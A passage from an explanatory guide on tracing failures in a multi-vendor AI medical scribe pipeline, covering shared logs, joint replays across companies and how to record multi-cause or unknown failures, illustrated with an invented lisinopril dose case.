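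A scribe with four stages is unlikely to have a failure this diffuse. The conflict over the meaning of "dose" comes closest, since each stage worked reasonably on its own and the defect was the lack of a shared definition. But the investigator can still identify that lack as the cause, which is more precise than blaming all the stages together.

### When no party holds the whole trace

A hospital may buy its scribe from a vendor that uses one company's speech recognition and another company's language model. Each then has only part of the record:

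| Party | What it can see | What it may be unable to see |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-to-text provider | The recording and the transcript | Everything that happened to the transcript afterward |
| Model provider | Requests, replies and model updates | Which reply reached the chart |
| Scribe vendor | The stages' inputs and outputs, prompts and settings | Changes inside the hosted models, and later changes to the chart |
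| Hospital | The chart, the signature and later complaints | Stages 1 to 3 |

Ojewale and colleagues note that no single organization controls a language model's full lifecycle and that failures emerge where one organization's work meets another's. They propose shared identifiers and event formats to connect the organizations' records. Signed pointers could link those records without copying them. Reid and colleagues recommend that each participant sign the records of its own agents. They point out that a signature commits the participant to its account of an action but does not prove that the action happened.

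Companies may read joined records differently because they use the same field name, such as "authorised" or "deadline", for different things. A format check at the boundary would pass, and both logs would show the same value. The contract between the companies should define these fields, including whether "dose" means a single dose or a daily total.

Even with shared logs, companies that test their components separately can miss a failure that those components cause together. Suppose one company runs stage 2, which chose the old dose, and another runs stage 3, whose prompt contains the sample entry for 20 mg. Each company replays the visit with only its own repair, finds no improvement, and could honestly report that its component didn't cause the failure. Only a replay with both repairs would show the 85-point improvement.

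When one stage makes an error and a later stage fails to catch it, separate tests have the opposite effect. The company behind stage 2 can show that a check at stage 4 would have gained 65 points, and the company behind stage 4 can show that a correct instruction from stage 2 would have gained 80. Both results are true, and each company can use the result of its own test to blame the other.

A hospital can reduce this problem by requiring joint replays in its contracts, using synthetic patients where possible. Reid and colleagues recommend shared test environments for similar reasons. They also advise organizations to decide in advance who is accountable for each part of a system, so that responsibility doesn't depend on later finding one decisive action. For a scribe, the contract could state who must warn the doctor about conflicting doses and who must inform affected patients, whatever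 the investigation finds.

### What to record when there is no single cause

A form that requires one cause encourages people to guess. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids this. It supports customer service agents for a food delivery company and uses their confirmed failures to retrain the model. Before a failure can affect training, the system looks for its cause in the model, the written policy or prompt, the tools and surrounding software, the judge that reported the failure, or the infrastructure. Where feasible, it replays the case while varying the model, the policy and prompt, and the tools independently. If it cannot isolate the cause, it keeps the label "multi-cause or unknown".

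If this system attributed a broken tool's failure to the model, training could teach the model to work around the tool. Only failures attributed to the model become training examples, and cases without a unique first error stay pending. The share of conversations with confirmed failures fell from 6.42% to 1.97% over five rounds of retraining. But Jiang and colleagues didn't compare versions with and without the cautious label, so the improvement doesn't show how much the label helped.

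It would be better to separate "multi-cause" from "unknown", because they require different work. If the investigator has shown that two faults contributed, the team can repair both. If the cause is unknown, the team needs more evidence. For the lisinopril visit, the record might contain:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Two contributing faults |
| Evidence | Stage 2 received both doses and chose the old one; stage 4 received the chart's 10 mg and gave no warning |
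| Fixes tested | Stage 2 corrected: +80 points; check added: +65; both: +85 |
| Fixes not tested | A reminder that asks the doctor to confirm changed doses |
| Missing records | The model provider's updates for October |
| Repairs and owners | New stage 2 prompt and new stage 4 check, both from the vendor |
| Temporary protection | The doctor confirms every changed dose by hand |
| Review | After 200 more visits in which a patient mentions two doses |

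The list of untested fixes matters because the shares would change if the team added another candidate. For an unexplained case such as Hyperscribe's contamination report, the record should also contain both patients' trace identifiers, the shared components that handled the traces and the versions that were live. The team should keep the full text of those traces while the case is open, even past the normal deletion date.

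A failure with two causes also needs its own row in the error table, which keeps the total correct and shows whether the same two stages often fail together. Failures with unknown causes should have a separate row, because a team that leaves them out will overstate how much of the problem its planned repairs can solve.
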